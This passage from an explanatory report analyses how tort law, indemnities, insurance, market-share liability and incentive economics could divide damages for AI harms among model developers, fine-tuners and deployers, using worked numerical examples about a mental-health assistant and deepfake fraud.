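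|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic can pay, no indemnity | $10 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Clinic can pay, full indemnity | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Clinic has $1 million, joint and several liability, with or without indemnity | $10 million | $9 million | $1 million |
| Clinic has $1 million, several liability, no indemnity | $4 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Clinic has $1 million, several liability, full indemnity | $3.7 million | $2.7 million | $1 million |

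Under joint and several liability, the indemnity is worthless to the developer. The patient can collect the full $10 million from the developer, which can then recover at most $1 million from the clinic. The developer could have claimed that $1 million as contribution even without the indemnity.

Under several liability, the indemnity reduces what the patient recovers. The patient has a $7 million claim against the clinic, and the developer has a $3 million indemnity claim for the share it paid. If the claims rank equally in bankruptcy, the patient gets $700,000 of the clinic's $1 million and the developer gets $300,000. The indemnity therefore costs the patient $300,000, even though the contract does not bind the patient.

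### Why firms that cannot pay take too little care

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that such a firm takes too little care because it has less to lose than the tort system assumes. Suppose a fine-tuner with $1 million can spend $200,000 on tests that would reduce the chance of a $10 million injury from 5% to 1%:

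Expected harm avoided = (5% − 1%) × $10 million = $400,000

Fine-tuner's own expected saving = (5% − 1%) × $1 million = $40,000

The tests would bring society benefits worth twice what they cost, but the fine-tuner would lose $160,000 by running them. The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a judgment-proof firm spends partly at its victims' expense, because money it has spent on care is no longer available to pay them. Here, that lowers the fine-tuner's real cost of testing by only about $2,000, or 1% of $200,000.

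Trout reports strong evidence from environmental law that firms with limited assets take less care. He also cites Judson Boomhower's research on oil and gas drilling to show that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

However, Trout considers it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay another $20 billion, which he estimates is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. In the patient's case, the fine-tuner or the clinic is much more likely to run out of money than a developer of that size.

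### How insurance changes the incentive

Insurance can restore the incentive to take care if the premium depends on the firm's precautions. Suppose the fine-tuner must carry $10 million of cover, and the insurer charges the expected loss. The premium is $500,000 without the tests and $100,000 with them. The fine-tuner saves $400,000 in premiums by spending $200,000 on tests.

If the insurer can't tell who has run the tests and charges every fine-tuner $300,000, running the tests saves a fine-tuner no money. The fine-tuner no longer risks even its own $1 million, so it has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers also face adverse selection, in which the riskiest firms are the most eager to buy cover. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, acknowledges both problems but expects insurers to price policies more accurately as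 they collect data.

The fine-tuner would not choose to buy even the accurately priced policy, because the tests and the lower premium together cost $300,000. If it runs no tests and stays uninsured, it expects to lose only 5% of $1 million, or $50,000. Trout therefore argues that judgment-proof firms will buy enough insurance only if the law requires it. A developer could achieve something similar by requiring insurance in its licence, and has good reason to do so where joint liability would leave it paying a customer's share.

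Insurers can also reduce harm by requiring safety tests, leaving policyholders to pay part of each loss, or refusing claims from those who break the policy's conditions. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles. But insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged policyholders to hide information.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but he expects insurance to do relatively little to prevent ordinary product accidents. He reasons that customers already punish makers of dangerous products by buying elsewhere. This seems less true in the patient's case, because a person in crisis cannot judge how often an assistant gives dangerous advice. Trout notes that firms tend to take less care when consumers cannot see how safe a product is.

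### AI exclusions and dedicated policies

According to Trout, insurance brokers in late 2025 expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, although few policies mentioned AI. A technology company's errors-and-omissions policy might cover claims over incorrect information, and its general liability policy might cover bodily injury from AI in a physical product. Both policies could fail to cover the patient's injury, because it is a bodily injury caused by software alone.

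Courts usually interpret ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, so insurers worried about AI have reason to exclude it explicitly. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion for several types of professional and management liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. If the fine-tuner's policy excludes bodily injury arising from generative AI, its insurer may owe nothing for the patient's claim.

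Such an exclusion can also undermine an indemnity that looks well funded. Customers often require a vendor to add them to its policy as an "additional insured". Fenwick's *Indemnifying AI output* warns that this offers little protection if the policy excludes AI risks, and Honigman's *AI insurance gap* advises companies to check what the vendor's policy covers. They should also check whether it covers promises made in contracts, because many liability policies exclude obligations that arise only from a contract.

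Even a policy that covers AI may pay too little to compensate everyone injured. Trout explains that a policy can limit the total payment for a single underlying error, however many lawsuits follow. If one faulty round of fine-tuning injures 50 patients and the limit is $5 million, the insurer may owe $5 million in total, an average of $100,000 per patient.

Some insurers now sell policies for AI. Lior names Munich Re and Vouch as early providers. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did initially, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy would suit a clinic whose assistant gets worse after an update, but it might pay nothing if the assistant had given dangerous advice in 20% of crisis conversations since its first day, because its performance would not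 have declined.

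## Market-share liability when the model cannot be identified

Insurance and indemnities help a plaintiff only after a court finds somebody liable, and the plaintiff must normally prove whose product caused the harm. That may be impossible if a criminal makes a fake video with one of several downloadable models and nobody can tell which. Some American courts faced a similar problem with a drug and created an exception called market-share liability, under which each company that could have made the harmful product pays in proportion to its sales.

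### The unidentified drug in *Sindell*

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic oestrogen sold to prevent miscarriages. The drug could cause cancer in daughters exposed before birth, but the cancer took at least 10 to 12 years to appear. By then few families could name the manufacturer. As Allen Rostron recounts in *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004), mothers had forgotten the brand, and pharmacies had lost or destroyed their records. About 200 companies had made DES, but only five were before the court when Sindell appealed.

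The Supreme Court of California, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), found that three existing theories did not fit:

- *Alternative liability* comes from a 1948 case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third and one shot hit his eye. Each hunter was liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. But both hunters were in court, whereas the company that made the pills for Sindell's mother might not have been among the five.
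- *Concert of action* requires a common plan. The drug companies had relied on one another's tests and marketing, but Sindell did not allege that they had agreed to leave out tests or warnings.
- *Industry-wide liability* comes from a case about blasting caps, whose makers had set safety standards through their trade association. The government set many of the standards for drugs.

By four votes to three, the court extended the rule about the hunters. A plaintiff could recover under these conditions:

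1. All the defendants made the product from an identical formula.
2. The plaintiff cannot identify the manufacturer, through no fault of her own.
3. She sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken.

The court declined to set a minimum share, although a law review article had suggested 75% to 80%. Each defendant pays its market share of the judgment unless it proves it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

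A company with 10% of the market probably did not supply any particular plaintiff, but over hundreds of cases it pays about 10% of the damages, which is roughly the harm its pills caused. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that the court had stopped requiring a match between wrongdoer and victim. He also thought it unfair that a plaintiff who could not name the manufacturer could sue a whole industry, while one who could name it might recover nothing if that company was bankrupt. The majority replied that careless companies should bear the loss rather than an innocent plaintiff. That reply is convincing when there are many similar injuries, because the errors in individual cases roughly cancel out. It would be less convincing after a single AI incident, where one developer caused all the harm.

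### Three versions of the rule

Other states changed the California rule when their own DES cases arrived.

| | California, *Sindell* | New York, *Hymowitz* (1989) | Wisconsin, *Collins* (1984) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the court divides the loss | By share of the relevant market, which trial courts define | By share of the national market | By the jury's comparison of fault, with market share as one factor |
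| A company proves that its pills could not have reached the mother | It owes nothing | It still pays if it sold DES for use in pregnancy | It owes nothing |
| Some makers are missing from the case | The plaintiff loses their shares | The plaintiff loses their shares | A sole defendant can owe the full damages |

The California entry in the last row reflects a 1988 decision, *Brown v. Superior Court*, which made the liability several.

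In *Write This Down*, Page (2019) defends New York's use of a national market with an example of two companies and two pharmacies. Company A supplies 90% of the DES at the first pharmacy and 10% at the second, and Company B supplies the rest, so each causes half of the harm. The first pharmacy has complete records, but the second has burned down. A court that looks at local sales would assign Company A 90% of the loss at the first pharmacy and, for lack of evidence, 50% at the second, which is 70% overall. National shares would give the correct figure of 50%. However, Pink Sheet, a drug industry trade publication, reports that New York's court conceded that national shares would probably not match the harm each company had caused within the state.

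Wisconsin's Supreme Court doubted that anyone could reconstruct the market, because companies had come and gone and many had no records. Its opinion, available on Justia, let a plaintiff sue a single company, which could then bring in others. Jurors could consider whether each company had tested the drug, warned about it, led or followed the industry, kept selling after it should have known of the danger, and tried to reduce the risk.

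Wisconsin's list of factors suits AI better than a rule based only on sales, because developers differ much more in their testing and safeguards than DES makers did in their formula. However, it gives a jury wide discretion, as ordinary comparative fault does.

### Why most courts require interchangeable products

Courts that accept market-share liability generally confine it to "fungible" (interchangeable) products. Rostron found only a handful of successful uses beyond DES, including a petrol additive, a vaccine and asbestos brake pads. By 2004, the highest courts of five states, including Illinois and Ohio, had indicated that they would not apply the doctrine to any product.

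Rostron separates three meanings of "fungible": products may do the same job, look the same, or carry the same risk. DES pills came in different colours, shapes and doses, but each milligram was equally dangerous, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the harm it caused. Rostron concludes that equal risk is the only kind of interchangeability the doctrine logically needs. A similar appearance just helps to explain why a plaintiff can't identify the maker.

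Courts have refused to apply market-share liability to lead paint because the amount of lead varied. In 2005, Wisconsin's Supreme Court nevertheless extended its version of the rule to the makers of white lead carbonate, a paint pigment. According to a Federalist Society commentary, the defendants had objected that the pigment varied between manufacturers and that paint companies decided how much of it to use. AI developers would make almost the same argument about fine-tuners.

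Wisconsin's legislature restricted the doctrine in 2011. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the plaintiff must have no other legal route to compensation and must sue the makers of at least 80% of the product sold in the state. The product must be complete, chemically and physically identical to the one that caused the harm, and sold without anything that identifies its maker. Competing language models would not count as identical, and a model inside another firm's app might not count as a complete product.

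Page would keep the requirement for two policy reasons. It encourages companies to make their products distinctive, so that victims can identify them, and it excludes makers of ingredients that go into many different products. A foundation model is usually that kind of ingredient.

The closest parallel to the DES cases is harm from one of many identical copies of an open-weight model. Suppose 20 hosting companies offer the same weights without adding filters, and a victim cannot learn which company ran the model. Every copy carries the same risk, so it would be reasonable to divide the hosts' liability by their shares of use. The developer would still be known.

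### Rivals at one layer

Market-share liability divides a loss among companies that do the same job. It does not determine how much developers should pay compared with fine-tuners or deployers. If a court first decided that the model's developer was responsible for $4 million of a $10 million loss, three possible developers with market shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would pay $2 million, $1.2 million and $0.8 million. The court would need another rule, such as comparative fault, to arrive at the $4 million.

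A federal appeals court enforced this limit in *Burton v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours* (2021). Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory* (2021) explains that the defendants had at various times made both lead pigment and paint containing other companies' pigment. The trial court let the plaintiffs apply Wisconsin's theory to both activities, and three defendants faced a $6 million judgment. The appeals court reversed, partly because the theory covered only pigment makers. By analogy, a plaintiff who cannot identify a model's developer could not use the developers' market shares to make a fine-tuner pay.

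### Weighting sales by danger

Rostron would let courts divide a loss among manufacturers whose products are not equally dangerous. He calls this proportional share liability and treats market share as one kind of evidence among several. A court could adjust sales figures using product tests, as he suggests for vaccines, or expert assessments, as he suggests for brake pads. For guns, he would divide responsibility for untraceable injuries using data on injuries that police have traced to particular manufacturers.

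Mark Geistfeld's *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* (2006) gives legal support for this approach. Geistfeld contends that the plaintiff proves causation against the defendants as a group, as the injured hunter did. Fairness then limits each defendant's liability to its responsibility within the group, which depends on the risk it created, not necessarily on its sales.

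Suppose anonymous criminals use voice-cloning models to impersonate relatives and extort money, and the victims suffer $10 million of harm. Three firms sell suitable models, and each is legally at fault for its lack of safeguards. Firm B's model causes four times as much harm per sale as the others. If *s* is a firm's share of sales and *d* is the relative danger of its model, its share of the loss is:

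firm's share = (*s* × *d*) / sum of (*s* × *d*) for all the firms

The weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for Firm A, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Firm B and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for Firm C, a total of 1.9.

| Firm | Share of sales | Relative danger | Pays by sales alone | Pays by sales and danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | $5 million | $2.6 million |
| B | 30% | 4 | $3 million | $6.3 million |
| C | 20% | 1 | $2 million | $1.1 million |

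Suppose Firm B adds safeguards that halve its model's danger. The total weight falls from 1.9 to 1.3, so the total harm falls from $10 million to about $6.8 million, a reduction of $3.2 million. If the court divides liability by sales alone, Firm B pays 30% of the smaller total and saves only about $0.95 million. Firms A and C receive the rest of the benefit although they did nothing. If the court also weighs danger, Firm B saves the full $3.2 million. Firm B would therefore pay for a $2 million safeguard under Rostron's rule but not under the ordinary one.

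The calculation assumes that criminals do not switch models. If everyone blocked by Firm B's safeguards used Firm A's model instead, the victims would be no better off.

Danger weights also increase what victims lose when the firm with the most dangerous model can't be made to pay. If liability is several and Firm B is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the victims recover $7 million under the sales rule but about $3.7 million under the weighted rule.

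Rostron accepts that his approach does not help when only one or a few makers' products had the defect, when the plaintiff encountered many kinds of hazardous product, or when it is uncertain whether the product caused the injury. The last limit is especially relevant to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, and a list of possible developers does not solve that problem.

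### Which AI harms fit

Lior believes market-share liability could work well for AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models use similar methods, and some injuries, such as those from AI-assisted gene editing, may appear only years later. She adds that the threat of shared liability would encourage companies to document and track their products. She justifies the doctrine morally by arguing that companies that learn from one another and follow the same safety standards are all partly responsible when a flawed product reaches the market.

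Her point about delayed harm is persuasive, because logs may be gone long before an injury appears. The argument from similarity is weaker, because models that use similar methods can carry very different risks, as the fine-tuning experiment by Cao and colleagues showed. Courts that insist on equal risk would probably reject her proposal unless they also accepted something like Rostron's weights. The large companies she has in mind also sell access mainly through their own servers, where account and usage records can often show which model produced an answer.

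No court appears to have applied market-share liability to an AI model. The doctrine is most plausible for harm from downloaded models, which leave no record with their developers. Even there, an anonymous deepfake or fraud campaign raises several difficulties:

- *The list of models.* The victim must show that the criminal probably used one of the defendants' models. If a hosted service or a private model could have produced the same video, the list may be too long or too uncertain.
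- *Fault.* Every defendant must have sold a defective product or acted carelessly. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, in *Deepfake Liability*, argue that generative AI companies are liable for design defects because their tools lack effective safeguards. That has to be true of each model in the case, and the decision to release open weights may itself be the careless act.
- *The criminal's role.* A developer may argue that the deliberate crime was a superseding cause.
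- *The type of loss.* Fraud usually causes financial loss, which negligence and product liability rarely cover. Lui and Miglionico, in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, argue that consumer protection law lacks a liability regime for such scams.

The patient injured by the mental-health assistant would seldom need the doctrine, because the clinic knows who sold the assistant and the fine-tuner should know whose model it used. The patient could need it if the fine-tuner sent each conversation to one of three developers' models, depending on price, and kept no logs. All three developers could then be in court, so the rule about the hunters might apply if each model was defective. If the court instead divided the loss by share, the fine-tuner's bills would be better evidence than national sales. Bills showing that 70% of its conversations went to one developer would give a much closer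 estimate of how likely that developer was to have supplied the harmful answer.

### What watermarks and fingerprints can identify

Better identification, for example through watermarks, would make market-share liability unnecessary in some cases. A watermark is a hidden signal that software adds to generated text, images or sound. One method for text uses a secret key to sort possible next words into two groups and makes the model slightly favour one group. Someone with the key can count the favoured words and calculate how unlikely that number would be by chance. Google adds a watermark called SynthID to content from its own generators.

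Watermarks work best on hosted services, where the developer controls the software that produces the output. The signal is weak in a short message, and rewriting the text can remove it. Users who download the weights run the software themselves, so they can often switch the watermark off. A watermark trained into the weights is harder to remove, but further training may still weaken it.

A model fingerprint is a pattern that distinguishes one model from others. Investigators can train a classifier on images from known models and test which model's images a disputed image most resembles. The classifier may be wrong if the image came from a model outside its training data, and compression or editing can hide the pattern. Another kind of fingerprint is a particular reply that only one model and versions derived from it will give to a secret prompt. Testing for it requires access to the suspect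 system, so it cannot identify the model behind an anonymous video. It could help the patient if the fine-tuner concealed whose model it had used and the assistant was still running.

Even an uncertain fingerprint may be useful evidence. If it shows an 80% chance that Firm B's model made a recording, a court can find that the model was probably responsible without an exception to the usual rule. If the chances are 45% for Firm A, 35% for Firm B and 20% for Firm C, no firm passes 50%. A court dividing a $10 million loss would still do better to use those figures than sales, because they concern the actual recording.

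The version of market-share liability a state adopts affects whether developers want their output to be identifiable. In California, a developer whose output always carries a watermark could try to escape liability by showing that the harmful recording has none. For an open model, that proof is weak if users can remove the watermark. In New York, such proof would not help a developer that had sold its model for the relevant use, so the developer would have less reason to add a watermark.

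### Measuring share and danger for free models

A free model has no sales from which to calculate market share, and download counts are a poor substitute because an automated system may download the same file thousands of times and a single download can supply a service with a million users. People also share copies and modified versions on other sites. A court could combine download counts with surveys and hosting companies' usage records, but criminals may choose very different models from other users.

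Danger is easier to test, because experts could give each model the same harmful tasks and count how often it completes them. For open weights, they should repeat the test after inexpensive fine-tuning, since a criminal can remove a model's refusals that way. The tests would measure what a model can do, but not how often people use it to cause harm.

With Rostron's method for guns, a court would not need to measure separately how much criminals use each model and how much harm it does. Suppose police have identified the model used in 190 similar frauds, for instance by examining seized computers, and found Firm A's in 50, Firm B's in 120 and Firm C's in 20. These counts reflect both use and harm, so the resulting shares of 26%, 63% and 11% match those in the weighted example. If the frauds differ in size, a court could count the money lost instead.

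The cases that police solve may not be typical. A model with a reliable watermark will appear more often among traced frauds because investigators can recognise its output. Using those cases to divide the untraced losses would penalise the developer for making its output traceable. Courts should therefore rely on evidence that does not depend on watermarks, such as the seized computers, or correct for the difference in traceability.

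### Pooled funds

A fund could compensate victims without making each of them prove a market share. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes shared responsibility for AI supply chains, modelled on Superfund, the American pollution cleanup law. Each contributor would owe its share unless it proved that it should not pay. Superfund is often harsher, because courts can make one polluter pay the whole cleanup cost unless it shows that the harm is divisible.

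The paper also points to a compulsory insurance pool for nuclear operators and a tax on vaccine doses that funds compensation for injuries. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. The paper presents such funds as a supplement to fault-based liability, not a replacement.

A compensation fund would help victims most when the model is unknown and some possible developers are bankrupt or abroad. Vaccine injury funds can be financed by a tax on each dose, but free models have no unit of sale, so legislators would have to tax something else. A tax on revenue would collect little from a developer that gives its model away. It would also not reward a developer for making its model safer unless the rate fell as the risk did.

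## How each sharing rule changes the incentive to take care

A rule for dividing damages also affects how many people get hurt, because a firm compares the cost of a precaution with the liability it would avoid. Economists who study liability usually look for the rule that minimises the combined cost of accidents and precautions. They measure the cost of accidents as expected harm, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

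### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued in 1970 that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed that courts ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. Courts would not have to make the comparison themselves, as they do in negligence cases when they decide whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent.

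Placing the whole loss on the firm that can prevent it at the lowest cost works best when one precaution by one firm is enough. Suppose a filter for crisis conversations would prevent $3 million of expected harm, whichever firm installed it. It would cost the fine-tuner $1.1 million, the developer $1.5 million and the clinic $1.8 million. If each firm bears a third of the loss, each saves only $1 million by installing the filter, so none does. If the fine-tuner bears the whole loss, it installs the filter. Guttel calls cases where any one firm's precaution is enough "alternative care" and notes that liability can be divided so that every firm's share is less than its cost of care.

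Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, analysed a case in which only the lowest-cost avoider should take care. Dillbary explains that a court can first hold both wrongdoers liable and then use indemnity to move the entire loss to that party.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, applies Calabresi's idea to AI. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024), she argues that judges relied on this reasoning when they extended product liability to cars, mass-produced goods and online sales. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024), she also finds it in *DeVries*, the Supreme Court's decision on asbestos parts added to equipment. The Court thought the equipment's maker would often be better placed than the part's maker to warn of the combined danger. She suggests that, by analogy, the developer of an image generator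 may have a duty to warn or add safeguards once it learns that customers are fine-tuning the model on child sexual abuse material.

That conclusion is sensible, but *DeVries* only partly supports it. The Court imposed a duty only where the product required the dangerous part, and an image generator does not require illegal training data. Sharkey's argument is stronger as a reason for courts to extend the law than as a description of current law.

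The test also has an economic limitation because it assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*. For AI harms, each available precaution is often only partly effective, and one firm's precaution may prevent injuries that the others would miss.

### Three safeguards and a fixed split

Suppose the mental-health assistant would cause an expected $12 million of harm if no firm took precautions. Each firm can install one safeguard, which reduces that harm by a fixed amount, whatever the other firms do. All three firms can pay their debts, and each is strictly liable for a fixed share of the harm that remains.

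A firm saves its share of the harm its safeguard prevents, so it acts only if:

firm's share > cost of safeguard / harm prevented

| Firm | Cost of safeguard | Harm prevented | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1.2 million | $3.0 million | More than 40% |
| Fine-tuner | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | More than 25% |
| Deployer | $0.4 million | $1.5 million | More than about 27% |

Every safeguard is worth its cost. Together they cost $2.2 million and prevent $6.9 million of harm, leaving $5.1 million of harm that still occurs. The next table shows what happens under different splits of liability, with shares listed in the order developer, fine-tuner, deployer.

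| Split | Who installs a safeguard | Remaining harm plus safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0/100/0 | Fine-tuner | $10.2 million |
| 30/50/20 | Fine-tuner | $10.2 million |
| Equal thirds | Fine-tuner and deployer | $9.1 million |
| 42/28/30 | All three | $7.3 million |

If the three parties split liability equally, the developer has no financial incentive to take care, because it would spend $1.2 million to save $1 million in liability. Under the 42/28/30 split, taking care saves the developer $1.26 million, the fine-tuner $0.67 million and the deployer $0.45 million, so all three do it.

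The cheapest-cost-avoider test doesn't lead to this split because it puts the whole loss on one party, which would leave the other two with no reason to take care. It's also unclear which party that would be, since the deployer has the cheapest safeguard, the fine-tuner prevents the most harm per dollar, and the developer prevents the most harm in total.

The 30/50/20 split might fairly reflect blame after an accident, but it leads only the fine-tuner to take more care. The shares that produce the best precautions depend on what each safeguard costs and achieves, which may have little to do with how badly each firm behaved.

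### When the required shares exceed 100%

Suppose the developer's safeguard costs $1.8 million instead of $1.2 million. It is still worth installing because it prevents $3 million of harm, but the developer will install it only if its share of liability is above 60%. The three firms' required shares then add up to about 112%, so no fixed split can give all three enough incentive to take care.

The best remaining choice is to give up one safeguard. Giving up the deployer's safeguard would lose $1.1 million in net benefit, compared with $1.2 million for the developer's and $1.8 million for the fine-tuner's. A court that wanted the best result from fixed shares would therefore give up the deployer's safeguard, even though it costs the least and prevents more than twice as much harm per dollar as the developer's.

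This is an example of the team problem. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies groups whose members share what they jointly produce. Each member bears the full burden of extra effort but receives only part of the benefit, so each is tempted to rely on the others. Rasmusen (1987) summarises the resulting theorem that no contract that divides all the output among a team's members can lead all of them to make an efficient effort.

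The mathematics is short. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the two main assumptions, that pay can depend only on total output and that the members' payments must add up to that total. For liability, replace output with harm. Society wants each firm to keep spending on care until one more dollar prevents only one more dollar of harm. A firm with share *s* instead stops when:

*s* × harm prevented by the last dollar = $1

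A firm that pays a share *s* of the damages has an incentive to take as much care as is best for society only if *s* is 100%. Giving three firms that incentive would require shares adding up to 300%, but the damages they divide add up to only 100%.

The 42/28/30 split avoids the problem only because each firm in the example has a single safeguard, which it either adopts or doesn't. If the developer could buy safety testing a dollar at a time, then with a 42% share of liability it would stop once the next dollar prevented less than about $2.38 of harm.

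Holmstrom's solution is to let the payments add up to more or less than the total. In liability law, each firm could pay for all the extra harm it causes, even if the payments together exceed the victim's loss. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) reports that Miceli and Segerson showed that such a rule leads firms to take efficient care and to decide efficiently whether to enter an activity.

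In the earlier test, replacing the developer's model lowered the 20% rate of dangerous advice by 18 percentage points, and leaving out the fine-tuning lowered it by 19. Under this rule, the developer would therefore pay 18/20 of a $10 million loss, or $9 million, and the fine-tuner would pay 19/20, or $9.5 million.

A court would then collect $18.5 million for a $10 million injury. If the patient kept the extra $8.5 million, people would have a reason to bring doubtful claims, so the money would have to go to the state, and ordinary compensation law has no mechanism for that.

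### How negligence can move all three firms

A negligence rule can give all three firms enough incentive to take care without collecting more than the loss. Suppose courts require each firm to install its safeguard, and a firm that fails to do so must pay for the harm the safeguard would have prevented. If the other two firms comply, the developer would save $1.8 million by skipping its safeguard but owe $3 million. In the same position, the fine-tuner would save $0.6 million and owe $2.4 million, and the deployer would save $0.4 million and owe $1.5 million. All three comply because each would owe more than it saved.

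The three firms would not all choose to be careless either. Skipping every safeguard would save them $2.8 million but cost them $6.9 million in damages. No matter how a court divided the damages, at least one firm would owe more than it had saved and would do better to comply. The same reasoning then applies to the other two. The law professors Kornhauser and Revesz make this argument about two companies that dump waste at the same landfill and are jointly and severally liable for negligence.

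Holmstrom's theorem does not apply to negligence because courts look at what each firm did, not only at the total harm. The firms also do not bear the whole loss under negligence, because when all three are careful, none is liable and patients bear the remaining $5.1 million.

Joint liability matters in the landfill example because Kornhauser and Revesz divide damages by the amount of waste. Under several liability, a careless company pays only its own share, and nobody pays the careful company's share. If courts assigned fixed thirds in the AI example, a careless developer would owe only $1 million of the $3 million it could have prevented, so it would skip the safeguard.

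That result applies less directly to states that divide damages by fault. If the developer is the only careless party, a jury should assign it 100% of the fault, so it pays the same amount under joint liability as under several liability. The problem returns if the jury assigns part of the responsibility to a firm that took care, perhaps because that firm is strictly liable for a defective product.

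Insolvency can change which rule better encourages care. Kornhauser and Revesz find that neither rule is always better when firms have limited assets. Joint liability makes a solvent firm pay a bankrupt partner's share, which gives it more reason to be careful. But the added liability may exceed the firm's own assets, in which case it behaves as if it were insolvent too, which they call a "domino" effect.

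Whether joint or several liability gives a developer more reason to take care depends on whether the precaution makes an accident less harmful or less likely. For example, a developer might have $4 million and face a $10 million loss if an accident happens. Under joint liability, it would lose all $4 million even if a faster shutdown system cut the loss to $8 million, so it has no reason to buy the system. Under several liability with a 30% share, the system would reduce what it owes from $3 million to $2.4 million. Joint liability gives the developer more reason to make the accident less likely, because it would lose $4 million in an accident instead of $3 million.

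#### What courts need to know

Under strict liability, a court dealing with a single injurer needs to know only the size of the harm. Under negligence, Shavell explains, it must also determine the best level of care and how much care the injurer took. With three firms, it must know what each safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents when the other firms take proper care.

Strict liability loses much of its advantage when a court must also divide the loss, because choosing a split such as 42/28/30 would require almost the same information about the costs and effects of precautions as setting a negligence standard.

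Mistakes lead to different problems:

- *The standard is too low.* If a court doesn't realise that the developer's safeguard is practical, the developer can leave it out and owe nothing.
- *The standard is too high.* Suppose a court demands extra testing that prevents no further harm. A fine-tuner that installed only its $0.6 million safeguard could be the sole careless firm and owe the remaining $5.1 million. It would rather meet any standard that cost less than $5.7 million. A strict causation rule prevents this waste, because the missing tests would not have prevented the injury.
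- *The standard is uncertain.* Shavell shows that firms may then take too much care, to reduce the chance that a court wrongly finds them negligent.
- *The court can't see the precaution.* A judge can check whether a fine-tuner ran a test, but not easily how attentively its staff read the results. Negligence does little to encourage care of that kind, while strict liability rewards it in proportion to the firm's share.

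Rules of proof also affect how liability is divided. Suppose the evidence in most cases shows a 45% chance that the developer's model was the source of the harm and a 55% chance that the fine-tuning was. If courts hold a firm liable only when it was more likely than not the cause, the fine-tuner pays all the damages in those cases and the developer pays none. If liability were proportional to those chances, the developer would pay 45% of the damages, which is enough for it to buy the $1.2 million safeguard.

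#### Shares that rise with carelessness

Many American juries can assign a share of liability to a strictly liable firm and increase it if the firm was also careless. This approach falls between fixed shares and a pure negligence rule. It can give every firm enough incentive to take care even when fixed shares do not.

In the earlier example, the developer's safeguard costs $1.8 million. Suppose that when all three firms take care, each pays a third of the remaining $5.1 million in harm, or $1.7 million. If the developer skips its safeguard, the harm rises to $8.1 million. If its share stayed at a third, it would owe $2.7 million, only $1 million more than if it had taken care. If the jury raised its share to 44%, it would owe about $3.56 million, or $1.86 million more. That slightly exceeds the cost of the safeguard, so the developer installs it. The other two firms already have enough reason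 to install theirs.

A rule that requires a court only to recognise carelessness and respond strongly enough seems more practical than one that requires it to calculate exact shares of liability. But the simpler rule works only if firms can predict the response, and juries may differ widely on the same facts.

### When firms can bargain around the rule

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that the legal division of a loss would not affect behaviour if people could bargain at no cost. His example is a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. If adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops, a liable rancher pays $3 for keeping it. A rancher who is not liable could receive up to $3 from the farmer for giving it up. Keeping the steer therefore costs the rancher $3 either way. Coase added that the law must still establish who is liable at the start,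 so that the parties know what they are trading.

By the same reasoning, the $1.8 million safeguard could still be installed. With equal thirds, the developer would save $1 million by installing it, so it would need at least another $0.8 million to agree. The fine-tuner and the deployer would save $2 million between them, so any payment between $0.8 million and $2 million would make all three better off. The legal split would determine which firm paid, but not whether patients got the safeguard.

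Coase considered costless bargaining very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Several of these steps are difficult in an AI supply chain:

- *Hidden care.* The fine-tuner can't easily see whether the developer has made the model's refusals sturdier, and won't pay for a safeguard that may not exist. Independent tests would help if they measured the right behaviour.
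- *Many customers.* If 2,000 fine-tuners would each save $1,000 from a safer model, they would save $2 million together. But none of them would pay the developer $0.8 million alone, and each would prefer that the others paid.
- *No contract.* A fine-tuner that downloads weights may never deal with the developer beyond accepting a licence. Injured bystanders have no contract with any of the firms. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, give unequal information and outside victims as reasons why AI needs liability rules as well as contracts.
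- *Insolvency.* A firm that cannot pay its share of the damages will not pay someone else to reduce them. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study agents who work in sequence on a project and conclude that Coase's result fails when their liability is limited, so the division among them matters.

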